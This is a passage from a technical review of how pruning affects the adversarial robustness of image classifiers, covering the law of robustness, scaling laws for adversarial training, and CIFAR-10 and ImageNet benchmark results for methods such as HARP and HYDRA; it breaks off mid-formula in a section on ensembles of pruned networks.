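In HYDRA's experiments, magnitude pruning reduced robust accuracy, and better masks avoided only about half of that loss. Part of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because a network with fewer weights has fewer ways to fit its training data smoothly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) formalizes this idea in a theorem called the law of robustness. The theorem is the most precise argument that parameter count itself matters, but it is only loosely connected to robust accuracy.

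### The law of robustness

A network f with p parameters and a single output learns from n examples, each with d input values and a label between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, so even predicting the average label for each possible input would give a mean squared error of σ². *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites a rate of 3.3% wrong labels for widely used data sets. With two-class labels, that rate makes σ² about 0.13. A network with a training error below σ² has memorised some of the noise.

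According to the law, with high probability over the training data, every such network with a training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Lip(f) is the network's Lipschitz constant, and C depends on how the inputs are distributed. The theorem assumes that σ² is positive, that the weights are not astronomically large, and that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere meet this condition.

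A network needs about n parameters to fit the labels of n training examples with d input values each, but about nd parameters to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded as n and d grow. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, that is about 50,000 parameters compared with 154 million.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is close to the best possible. A function with a smooth bump at each training input, whose height equals the label, fits every label using only n(d + 1) parameters while keeping its Lipschitz constant bounded.

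### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function of a random input rarely strays far from its average. For every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L,

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt² / (2cL²)),

where E f is the average output and c is a constant, equal to 1 for suitably scaled Gaussian data. With d = 3,072 and L = 10, the output differs from its average by 1 or more with a probability below one in two million. With L = 100, the right-hand side is above 1, so the formula rules nothing out.

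For random labels that are equally likely to be −1 or 1, the proof has four steps:

1. Choose one function before seeing the data. If its average output is zero or more, it has to fall at least 1 below that average on every input labelled −1. If the average is negative, it has to rise more than 1 above it on every input labelled 1.
2. About n/2 inputs have the difficult label. The inputs are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the function fits them all with a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
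3. Among N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²). This stays tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².
4. If each parameter has K distinguishable values, the network can compute at most K^p functions, so log N is at most p · log K. Fitting the labels then requires L to be at least about √(nd/(p · log K)).

The full proof also covers networks that fit the labels imperfectly. If the training error is below σ² − ε, the outputs must correlate with the label noise, which isoperimetry makes unlikely for any single smooth function.

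### The bound for a pruned ResNet-18

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million parameters. The table gives √(nd/p) for this network, without the constant and logarithmic factors.

| Sparsity | Remaining weights | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 40 | Relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 million | 3.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 million | 11.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 110,000 | 37.4 | 4.3 | 10 |

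The last column depends only on sparsity, but the absolute values depend heavily on d. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with d replaced by a smaller "effective dimension". They cite estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had an effective dimension of 40, nd would be 2 million. A ResNet-18 would still have that many weights at 82% sparsity, so moderate pruning would remove only spare parameters.

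The constants matter even more. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves a version with explicit constants:

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), with Q = p · log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ).

W is the range of the parameters, J measures how strongly the output depends on them, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Even when ε, c, W and J all take their most favourable value of 1, the guaranteed Lipschitz constant is only about 0.004 for the dense ResNet-18 and 0.04 at 99% sparsity. Any function that outputs 1 at one point of a unit sphere and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the points are at most 2 apart. The explicit bound would exceed 1 only for a network with at most about 150 parameters.

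The constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, so the true threshold may be far higher. Still, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a real ResNet-18. The factors of 3.2 and 10 describe how a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows, and the network's actual constant may be well above that bound both before and after pruning.

### How the choice of mask counts

If someone fixes the mask before seeing the data, the parameter count in the law is the number of remaining weights, s. Choosing the mask after seeing the data gives the network more ways to fit the data. There are at most p^s ways to choose s of the original p weights, so log N grows from about s · log K to at most s · log(pK). Bubeck and Sellke conclude that a small network compressed from a large one is still subject to the law, because the original size enters only through a logarithm. They make this point about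 distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, but their formula for sparse weights applies directly to pruning.

Suppose the 11-million-parameter network stores each weight in 8 bits, for a total of 88 million bits. At 90% sparsity, the remaining weights take 8.8 million bits, and recording their positions takes up to 5.2 million more. The bound then rises 2.5-fold, instead of the 3.2-fold it would rise if only the weights were counted. At 99% sparsity, the weights and their positions each take about 0.9 million bits, and the bound rises 7-fold instead of 10-fold.

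A mask needs to count toward the number of parameters only to the extent that it depends on the training data. Peter describes a 2024 extension of the law by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, whose effective parameter count includes the mutual information between the mask and the data. A random mask therefore adds nothing, while a mask learned from the data can add as much as its full length in bits. HYDRA's search made a naturally trained VGG-16 fairly robust through the mask alone, which illustrates how much information a mask can hold.

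Counting weights can also overestimate what a network can compute. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, studied two-layer networks whose output is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, or "kinks". One version of Shmalo's law uses the number of distinct kinks instead of the number of hidden units. Suppose 1,000 hidden units form 500 pairs, and both units in a pair switch on for exactly the same inputs. Merging each pair halves the number of parameters without changing the function or its Lipschitz constant, so pruning that removes only this kind of redundancy does not reduce robustness.

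### Data without isoperimetry

Real photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their bound is of order ε · √(n/p), without the factor of d. Without ε and the constants, the bound is 0.07 for the dense ResNet-18, 0.21 at 90% sparsity and 0.67 at 99%. Pruning raises this bound by the same factors as the one that assumes isoperimetry, but a smooth fit might need only about n parameters. Here n is 50,000, and a ResNet-18 has more weights than that even at 99.5% sparsity.

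Peter considers distributions between these two cases, whose extreme values are more common than isoperimetry allows but still exponentially rare. Bubeck and Sellke's rate still holds if Q is at most 61n. The dense ResNet-18 far exceeds that limit, so its guaranteed bound is lower and roughly proportional to 1/p instead of 1/√p. Removing 90% of the weights would then raise the bound almost tenfold, from a much lower starting point. Even how fast the bound grows with sparsity therefore depends on an assumption about the data that nobody has verified for photographs.

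Wu and colleagues also proved a bound of order ε · n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters, so a large enough data set makes a smooth fit impossible. The bound does not prevent a smooth fit on CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004.

### Why the bound does not predict robust accuracy

A network can have more parameters than the law requires and still be easy to attack. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, which train only the last layer on top of fixed random features. In their setting, no number of parameters makes these models robust. The law gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

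The law also concerns training error, whereas robust accuracy measures performance on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address part of it. If R is the loss on the unaltered training examples and an attacker can move each input by a distance of up to ρ, the loss on the attacked training examples is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new examples it cannot be lower than the noise level σ², so

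robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. A smoother network that has memorised noise has a lower error on attacked training examples, but it cannot predict the noise in new labels. More and colleagues derive a Lipschitz bound from this gap. Across all smooth functions, this bound has the same order, n^(1/d), as that of Wu and colleagues. Among functions with a small error, it also depends on the attack radius. More and colleagues analyse smooth functions in general and don't involve p, so their analysis doesn't connect parameter count to robust accuracy.

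For a classifier, the Lipschitz constant can be misleading by itself. Dividing all of a network's output scores by ten reduces the constant tenfold but changes no prediction and protects no image. For this reason, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. For a finite set of classifiers, they prove that any classifier that fits the training labels better than the noise allows has a stability below

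max{ (3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/ε)) },

where K is a constant and p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which must be at least n. Reducing p tenfold lowers the first term by a factor of 3.2. The second term doesn't contain p, so this upper limit stops falling at some point.

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The narrowest network with eight hidden layers never reached that level. Among the others, stability increased with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy for these networks was only about 50%, so it is unclear how far the result extends to good classifiers.

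Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is roughly one to ten million. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million, which roughly agrees with that estimate. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. Taken literally, this estimate would mean that dense ImageNet networks were already too small before any pruning.

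Pruning results undermine the MNIST comparison. Ye and colleagues' smallest pruned network reached a similar robust accuracy with about a fifteenth of the parameter count at which the jump occurred. This suggests that the jump came largely from the difficulty of training small networks. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the pruned network misclassified 3.8% of unaltered test images and may never have fitted its training data below the noise level.

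The law also doesn't apply to a network that hasn't memorised noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early prevents this memorisation, and that earlier experiments had found that it helps robustness. For example, the dense ResNet-18 in *Sparsity Winning Twice* was much more robust at its best point in training than at the end. A pruned network whose training is stopped at the right time may therefore be more robust than a dense one that is trained for longer.

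### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Measurements on adversarially trained networks give a more direct picture of how much size matters. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They used four sizes of WideResNet, a widened version of ResNet, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million synthetic images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each range of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, and fitted

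accuracy = C · (compute)^0.01.

According to this formula, ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise 60% to only 61.4%. Compute also increases with longer training and stronger attacks, so the exponent doesn't measure the effect of parameter count alone. Model size, synthetic data and the choice of loss function were the three most useful predictors of robustness, and model size mattered more when synthetic data were available.

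Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network with 63.58% robust accuracy. They matched its design and settings as far as they could determine them, but reached 59.92%. This 3.7-point gap is more than twice the gain their formula predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. Small differences in robustness between networks from different laboratories may therefore have little to do with size.

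Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of size and data. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the adversarial loss with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains with unlimited amounts of both. In this version of the formula, B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The other letters are fitted constants. Reducing N tenfold multiplies the first term by 10^α and leaves the other two unchanged. If the network was already larger than its training data justified, the first term is small and the reduction costs little.

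The previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was such a network, with 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same training compute on a network with 79 million parameters and reached 71.59%. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of images processed, so the smaller network could process about 3.4 times as many images. Its advantage came from this additional data. A network with 70% fewer parameters can therefore be slightly more robust if it trains for long enough. The extra training of HARP's pruned networks may have helped them in the same way.

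The same formula gives the extra compute needed to train a smaller network to the same loss. Halving N from the most efficient size requires about 10% more compute and about 2.2 times as many images. As the network becomes smaller, its size term grows, and eventually no amount of data can make up for it. A developer who prunes a network and fine-tunes it briefly doesn't provide this extra training, so these results don't imply that ordinary pruning can reach the same loss with as little extra compute.

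Scaling up still raised accuracy. With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, a record in 2024. But their formulas predict that accuracy will level off near 90% however large the networks and data sets become, partly because some attacks change what the image shows. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified. Based on their answers, the team judged 727 invalid, including some that clearly showed an object of another class.

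### Size and robustness without adversarial training

Naturally trained networks of every size have no robust accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit, but their robustness differs under smaller perturbations. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, trained three types of network, two on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, at ten widths each. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and AutoAttack at increasing perturbation limits, and checked PGD for known failures of gradient-based attacks. The larger networks made fewer errors under attack, including at sizes where extra parameters no longer improved clean accuracy.

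They also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' constants gave upper bounds that were too loose to show any trend. Lower estimates, taken from the steepest slopes found near the test images, were smaller for the more robust ResNets and fully connected networks. This is the direction the law of robustness predicts, but it doesn't test the predicted factor of √(1/p).

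A 2025 comparison covers a much wider range of models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the image is altered, and fitted

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters).

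Each tenfold increase in model size is associated with a 13.4-percentage-point drop in success rate. The larger models had usually also trained on more data (the correlation was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a drop of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a drop of only 0.5 points.

"Attack" has a broad meaning in this study. The alterations were random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and artistic renderings of the same classes. None of them used a model's gradients to find the change that would harm it most, and Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as future work. Their results therefore mainly concern accuracy on shifted data.

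Models of similar size also differed greatly. SwinV2-L has 198 million parameters, for which the formula predicts a success rate of about 30%, but the measured rate was 16.8%. This 13-point difference is as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold change in size. Training on masked images brought a ResNet-50 close to human accuracy on one type of mask without adding parameters, although the improvement didn't carry over to masks in new colours.

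### Separately trained networks and pruned networks

All of these scaling studies compared separate models of different sizes, none of which was a pruned copy of another. The trends they found may therefore not hold when a single model is pruned.

Suppose a tenth of the units in every layer of a network output zero for every image. Deleting them removes about 19% of the weights and changes no prediction, but Zimmerli and colleagues' formula, if applied to pruning, would predict a rise of about 1.2 points in the attack success rate. The formula could also underestimate the damage from pruning. Ye and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNets usually fell to chance accuracy when pruned without retraining. A curve fitted to separately trained networks cannot show this drop, because each of those networks was trained at its own size.

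The FlyingBird experiments showed that a sparse network can also be more robust than a small dense network with about as many weights. A curve based on parameter count alone would predict about the same robustness for both.

Large models often also have more training data, newer designs and more carefully chosen settings, and a statistical fit to 36 models can only partly separate these influences from the effect of size. Pruning keeps the original design and data, but fine-tuning adds training that the dense network may not have had.

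The studies also cover few networks as small as a heavily pruned one. The smallest network had 36 million parameters in Debenedetti and colleagues' experiments, 20 million in Zimmerli and colleagues' and 6 million in Bartoldson and colleagues'. A ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity has 1.1 million. Although robustness rises slowly with parameter count among the largest networks, it may fall faster as small networks shrink. In Ye and colleagues' much smaller dense ResNets, halving the width from 16 to 8 lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points, while halving it from 2 to 1 lowered it by 8.1 points.

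## How much robustness pruned image classifiers lose under strong attacks

Running the same strong attack on a dense network and on its pruned copies directly measures how much robustness pruning removes. The largest test of this kind is the benchmark in the adversarial pruning survey by Piras and colleagues, published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025.

### The benchmark

Piras and colleagues count only nine of their 26 surveyed methods as tested with AutoAttack in the original papers, although the survey's table marks ten. Most of the other papers, a few of which predate AutoAttack, relied on PGD, in three cases with fewer than ten steps.

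Piras and colleagues report 11 usable implementations, but their results name only ten methods. All ten can remove individual weights (unstructured pruning), and four can also remove whole filters (structured pruning), which makes 14 versions. They planned to run each version on two networks (ResNet-18 and VGG-16) and two data sets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN house numbers) at three sparsities, or 168 pruned networks. Unstructured pruning removed 90%, 95% or 99% of the weights. Structured pruning removed 50%, 75% or 90%, because networks tolerate less of it. They then ran AutoAttack on every test image with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

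Fourteen of the 168 results are missing, all on SVHN, where some methods failed to train, so Piras and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, two methods, MAD and RST, scored about 5 and 15 points below their published results, so problems with the re-runs may partly explain their low scores.

### Losses on CIFAR-10

The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 after unstructured pruning. R-ADMM is the method of Ye and colleagues. PwoA prunes in a similar way and then trains the sparse network to imitate the dense one. MAD estimates how much removing each weight would raise the adversarial loss. FlyingBird trains a sparse network from the start.

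| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| R-ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

At 90% sparsity, the five methods that started from a dense network lost between 0.7 and 4.1 points. At 99%, they lost between 4.0 and 20.5 points, so the choice of method mattered far more at the higher sparsity. A small loss can reflect a weak starting network. R-ADMM lost only 0.7 points at 90% sparsity, but its network was still less robust than HARP's.

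HARP's robust accuracy barely changed between 90% and 99% sparsity. Its clean accuracy was higher at 99% sparsity (83.11%) than before pruning (81.30%), probably because HARP trains the remaining weights further after pruning.

In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues later retrained HARP and HYDRA with the same training loss throughout and again measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. This time, HARP's robust accuracy did not stay flat under pruning.

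| Network | Method | Dense | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | HARP | 49.36% | 48.86% | 49.47% | 48.29% | 42.24% |
| ResNet-18 | HYDRA | 49.36% | 47.55% | 46.76% | 42.95% | 36.10% |
| VGG-16 | HARP | 45.09% | 45.20% | 45.53% | 44.74% | 41.38% |
| VGG-16 | HYDRA | 45.09% | 44.63% | 43.07% | 40.75% | 33.24% |
| WRN-28-4 | HARP | 50.12% | 50.08% | 50.52% | 50.57% | 44.68% |
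| WRN-28-4 | HYDRA | 50.12% | 50.17% | 50.17% | 49.22% | 42.28% |

In these runs, HARP lost at most 1.1 points up to 95% sparsity and between 3.7 and 7.1 points at 99%. For ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, the standard deviation was 0.13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the benchmark's 45.50%. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a CIFAR-10 network pruned with a good method loses zero to four points at 90% sparsity and about four to seven at 99%.

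### Magnitude pruning with layer-wise sparsity

On CIFAR-10, HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods in the benchmark to keep more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, and they did so with both networks. Piras and colleagues suggest that the two methods did well because they adjust the sparsity of each layer. To find out how much of this benefit is available with little computation, Piras and colleagues combined magnitude pruning with Layer-wise Adaptive Magnitude Pruning (LAMP), which sets each layer's sparsity without extra training.

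LAMP scores each weight by dividing its square by the sum of the squares of that weight and all larger weights in the same layer. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network. For example, if one layer has three weights of 1 and a second has weights of 3, 1 and 1, the scores are 1, 0.50 and 0.33 in the first layer and 1, 0.10 and 0.09 in the second. To remove two of the six weights, LAMP takes both small weights from the second layer, where the weight of 3 lowers their scores. Equal sparsity would take one from each layer. The largest weight in every layer scores 1, the maximum, which protects layers from being removed entirely.

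The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Network | Magnitude pruning | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| ResNet-18 | With LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| VGG-16 | Plain | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| VGG-16 | With LAMP | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

LAMP added 2.4 to 6.9 points. At 99% sparsity, it beat five of the ten adversarial pruning methods on each network, even though its pruning criterion doesn't factor in attacks. It was still 8.5 points below HARP on ResNet-18, so learning the layer sparsities and the scores can be worth the effort.

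Barsbey and colleagues found a similar benefit when they removed filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18. They removed filters from each layer until the discarded ones accounted for a fixed share of that layer's total weight, rather than removing the same share of filters from every layer. They also added a training penalty that kept the largest filters similar in size. Together, the changes improved clean and robust accuracy after pruning.

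Letting a method prune layers unequally does not guarantee that the network stays more robust. MAD can also prune layers unequally, but it lost 14 points on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, while HYDRA, which prunes every layer equally, lost eight.

### How far the original papers overestimated robustness

AutoAttack scores in the benchmark were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the PGD scores in the original papers at the same or similar sparsities. TwinRep, which trains each weight as the product of two numbers, had a published PGD score of 49.30% for ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, but scored 42.93% under AutoAttack in the benchmark. R-ADMM had a published score of 47.00% at 93.75% sparsity, but its benchmark score was only 43.68% at 90% sparsity, even though more weights remained.

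Part of this difference comes from retraining the networks, and part from the stronger attack. Dense networks also score lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the difference does not by itself show that pruning creates false robustness. *Two is Better than One* (Jung and Song, 2025) tests the same CIFAR-10 networks under both attacks, which allows a fairer comparison. The dense ResNet-18 scored 56.14% under PGD and 48.02% under AutoAttack, a gap of 8.1 points. At 80% sparsity, the gap was 4.1 points for R-ADMM, 7.2 for HARP and FlyingBird, and 9.2 for HYDRA. PGD overestimated the robustness of these pruned networks about as much as that of the dense one.

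RST, which leaves the weights at their random starting values, was an exception. Its ResNet-18 scored 41.01% under PGD but only 18.38% under AutoAttack. At 90% sparsity, its AutoAttack score in the benchmark was even lower, at 14.31%, but *S2AP* reported 34.42% for the same method and sparsity. Differences in how researchers implement and train a method can evidently affect its score as much as the choice of attack.

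An earlier re-evaluation suggests that PGD may overestimate robustness more for sparser networks. In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) compared published or library-reported scores with AutoAttack results for 12 networks from HYDRA, R-ADMM and ATMC, a method that combines pruning with lower-precision weights. AutoAttack gave a lower score for 11 of the 12, by up to seven points. For all six pairs of networks, the drop was larger at 95% sparsity than at 90%. But they attacked only 1,000 images, so chance can shift a score near 40% by about three points. In the later benchmark, all three methods that allow the same comparison on ResNet-18 had the smaller drop at 95%.

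### Structured and unstructured pruning at equal sparsity

Four methods in the benchmark offer both kinds of pruning at 90% sparsity. The table shows their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ResNet-18, unstructured | ResNet-18, structured | VGG-16, unstructured | VGG-16, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 41.59% | 42.83% | 35.62% |
| R-ADMM | 43.68% | 37.30% | 39.92% | 31.79% |
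| PwoA | 45.35% | 28.56% | 30.49% | 18.39% |
| TwinRep | 42.93% | 44.30% | 41.84% | 42.14% |

With HARP, R-ADMM and PwoA, structured pruning reduced robustness by 3.8 to 16.8 points more than unstructured pruning did. Ye and colleagues found the same ranking at equal numbers of weights. With TwinRep, the structured networks were slightly more robust and had higher clean accuracy. However, TwinRep uses a different product of numbers for channels than for individual weights, so its two columns differ in training method as well as mask shape. On SVHN, TwinRep's unstructured networks were more robust than its structured ones, by 0.7 and 1.6 points.

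### Do more remaining weights mean more robustness?

Ma and colleagues hypothesized that structured pruning is safer because it leaves more weights at the same clean accuracy. HARP's ResNet-18 results seem to count against this. The structured network with half its weights left had 42.73% robust accuracy, while the unstructured one with 1% left had 45.50%. On VGG-16, the corresponding figures were 40.01% and 42.02%.

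This comparison shows that the number of remaining weights alone does not determine robustness. It cannot settle the hypothesis, because the two ResNet-18 networks also differ in clean accuracy (77.38% for the structured one and 83.11% for the unstructured one). The structured network may have trained badly, since a version with a quarter of its weights left had higher clean accuracy, at 80.06%. In *S2AP*, HARP kept 48.28% robust accuracy after removing enough channels from a ResNet-18 to cut its arithmetic operations fifteenfold. The other three methods gave the opposite result from HARP. With TwinRep, for example, the structured ResNet-18 at 50% sparsity scored 45.58% and the unstructured one at 99% scored 36.10%.

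Some networks in the benchmark happen to match in clean accuracy, although Piras, Ye, Wang and their colleagues did not set out to compare the two kinds of pruning at equal clean accuracy. The next table lists every CIFAR-10 pair from the same method whose clean accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points and in which the structured network keeps more weights. Each cell gives the structured network first.

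| Method and network | Weights left | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-ADMM, ResNet-18 | 50% / 5% | 79.27% / 79.33% | 42.68% / 42.56% |
| PwoA, ResNet-18 | 50% / 10% | 83.44% / 83.29% | 44.79% / 45.35% |
| PwoA, ResNet-18 | 10% / 1% | 76.41% / 76.33% | 28.56% / 28.95% |
| R-ADMM, VGG-16 | 50% / 10% | 74.58% / 74.76% | 39.67% / 39.92% |

In each pair, the structured network kept five or ten times as many weights, but the robust accuracies differed by less than 0.6 points. The structured network was less robust in seven of the ten SVHN pairs that matched as closely in clean accuracy. The differences in robust accuracy were much larger on SVHN, where the structured network ranged from 5.1 points lower to 3.9 points higher than the other network in its pair.

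These pairs are the closest available test of the hypothesis, and they do not support it. But the matches are accidental and come from two data sets of small images, and all the networks were adversarially trained, whereas Ma and colleagues pruned naturally trained ones. A proper test would adjust each network's sparsity until the clean accuracies matched and repeat the training several times.

The CIFAR-10 pairs also suggest that clean accuracy is a fair guide to robustness within a single pruning method, but it is a poor guide across methods. HYDRA's ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity and PwoA's at 99% both have about 76% clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies are 42.45% and 28.95%.

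### Robustness at other perturbation limits

A ranking at 8/255 may not hold at smaller or larger perturbation limits, so Piras and colleagues also drew robustness curves, which plot robust accuracy against the limit. They used the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack, which searches for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. One run is enough to draw the whole curve. Suppose the smallest successful changes to five images are 0, 3/255, 7/255, 9/255 and 15/255, where 0 means the network already misclassifies the image. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a limit of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255.

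A poorly tuned attack would overestimate these distances. For each network, Piras and colleagues searched for the best attack settings on 2,048 images and then attacked the remaining test images.

For unstructured pruning on CIFAR-10, the most robust method depended on the perturbation limit. HARP led at small limits and HYDRA at large ones, while FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255. HARP's lead at small limits partly reflects its higher accuracy without an attack. At 90% sparsity on ResNet-18, that accuracy is 83.38% for HARP, 80.69% for FlyingBird and 76.74% for HYDRA. HYDRA's accuracy falls more slowly as the attack grows stronger.

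FlyingBird's high AutoAttack scores therefore depend partly on the limit that researchers use. Of the 26 methods' papers, only HYDRA's reported results for several limits.

### Which images pruning loses

In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras and colleagues also asked which CIFAR-10 test images a network gets wrong only after pruning. They used FMN to estimate how far each image lies from the dense network's decision boundary, and compared the dense and pruned networks' predictions on the unaltered images.

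The 12 pruned networks misclassified 3.2% to 6.0% of all test images after the dense network had classified them correctly, and they corrected the dense network's errors on 1.1% to 5.0%. These changes can almost cancel out in overall accuracy. R-ADMM's ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity got 4.53% of the images newly wrong and 4.58% newly right, so its accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, although about one answer in eleven switched between right and wrong.

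The lost images were mostly close to the dense network's decision boundary. A randomly chosen lost image was closer to the boundary than a randomly chosen retained image with a probability of 89% to 96%, depending on the network. If distance were irrelevant, the probability would be 50%. The link was weaker for corrected images, at 64% to 80%.

Piras and colleagues infer that pruning moves the boundary only slightly, and propose a training procedure that weights images by their distance from it. They did not test this idea. They also did not run a control that gave the dense network the same additional training without pruning. Any retraining is most likely to change the classification of images near the boundary, so removing weights may not have caused all the losses.

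These results concern clean accuracy more than robustness. If a change smaller than 8/255 could already fool the dense network on an image, and the pruned network misclassifies that image even without an attack, clean accuracy falls but robust accuracy does not. Robust accuracy falls when pruning moves the decision boundary to within 8/255 of an image that was previously farther from it, and the study did not measure how often this happens.

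### ImageNet and vision transformers

Pruning reduces robustness more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, as reported in *S2AP*.

| Sparsity | HARP | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 60.25% / 36.82% | 60.25% / 36.82% |
| 80% | 61.48% / 33.01% | 51.36% / 29.71% |
| 90% | 54.93% / 24.05% | 48.11% / 20.13% |
| 95% | 40.74% / 21.12% | 33.29% / 16.43% |
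| 99% | 28.65% / 12.92% | 26.07% / 11.40% |

At 80% sparsity, HARP raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered robust accuracy by 3.8 points. At 90% sparsity, it lowered robust accuracy by 12.8 points. In the earlier benchmark, ResNet-50 networks pruned to 90% sparsity had similar scores, 23.35% with HARP and 21.36% with HYDRA.

The size of the loss is less certain than these scores suggest. Zhao and Wressnegger measured a robust accuracy of 28.79% for their dense ResNet-50, and a loss of only 6.2 points at 90% sparsity. *S2AP* used the dense network they released, but reports its robust accuracy as 36.82%. The tests must have differed, but these figures don't show how.

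Some of the extra damage on ImageNet may come from shorter training. *S2AP* fine-tuned its ImageNet networks for 25 epochs, using a faster form of adversarial training, compared with 100 epochs for its CIFAR-10 networks. A classifier for 1,000 classes may also have fewer redundant weights than one for ten.

Adversarial pruning has barely been tested on vision transformers. *S2AP* includes what Piras and colleagues believe is the first such experiment, which used HYDRA to prune a small transformer on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell from 26.45% at 20% sparsity to 24.71% at 50%. The paper reports no score for the dense transformer, and the pruned versions classified only about 64% of unaltered images correctly, so the results are a weak basis for predicting how larger transformers would perform.

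### Ensembles of pruned networks

Jung and Song tried to recover lost robustness by combining several very sparse networks. Their method, Efficient Ensemble Defense, prunes one dense network in 12 ways, pairing each of four kinds of importance score with three overlapping parts of the training data. For a total sparsity of 80%, they pruned each sub-network to 95%, so four of them together hold 20% of the dense network's weights.

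The method chooses sub-networks that tend to fail on different images. It measures their diversity as

RD = 1 − p_two / p_one,

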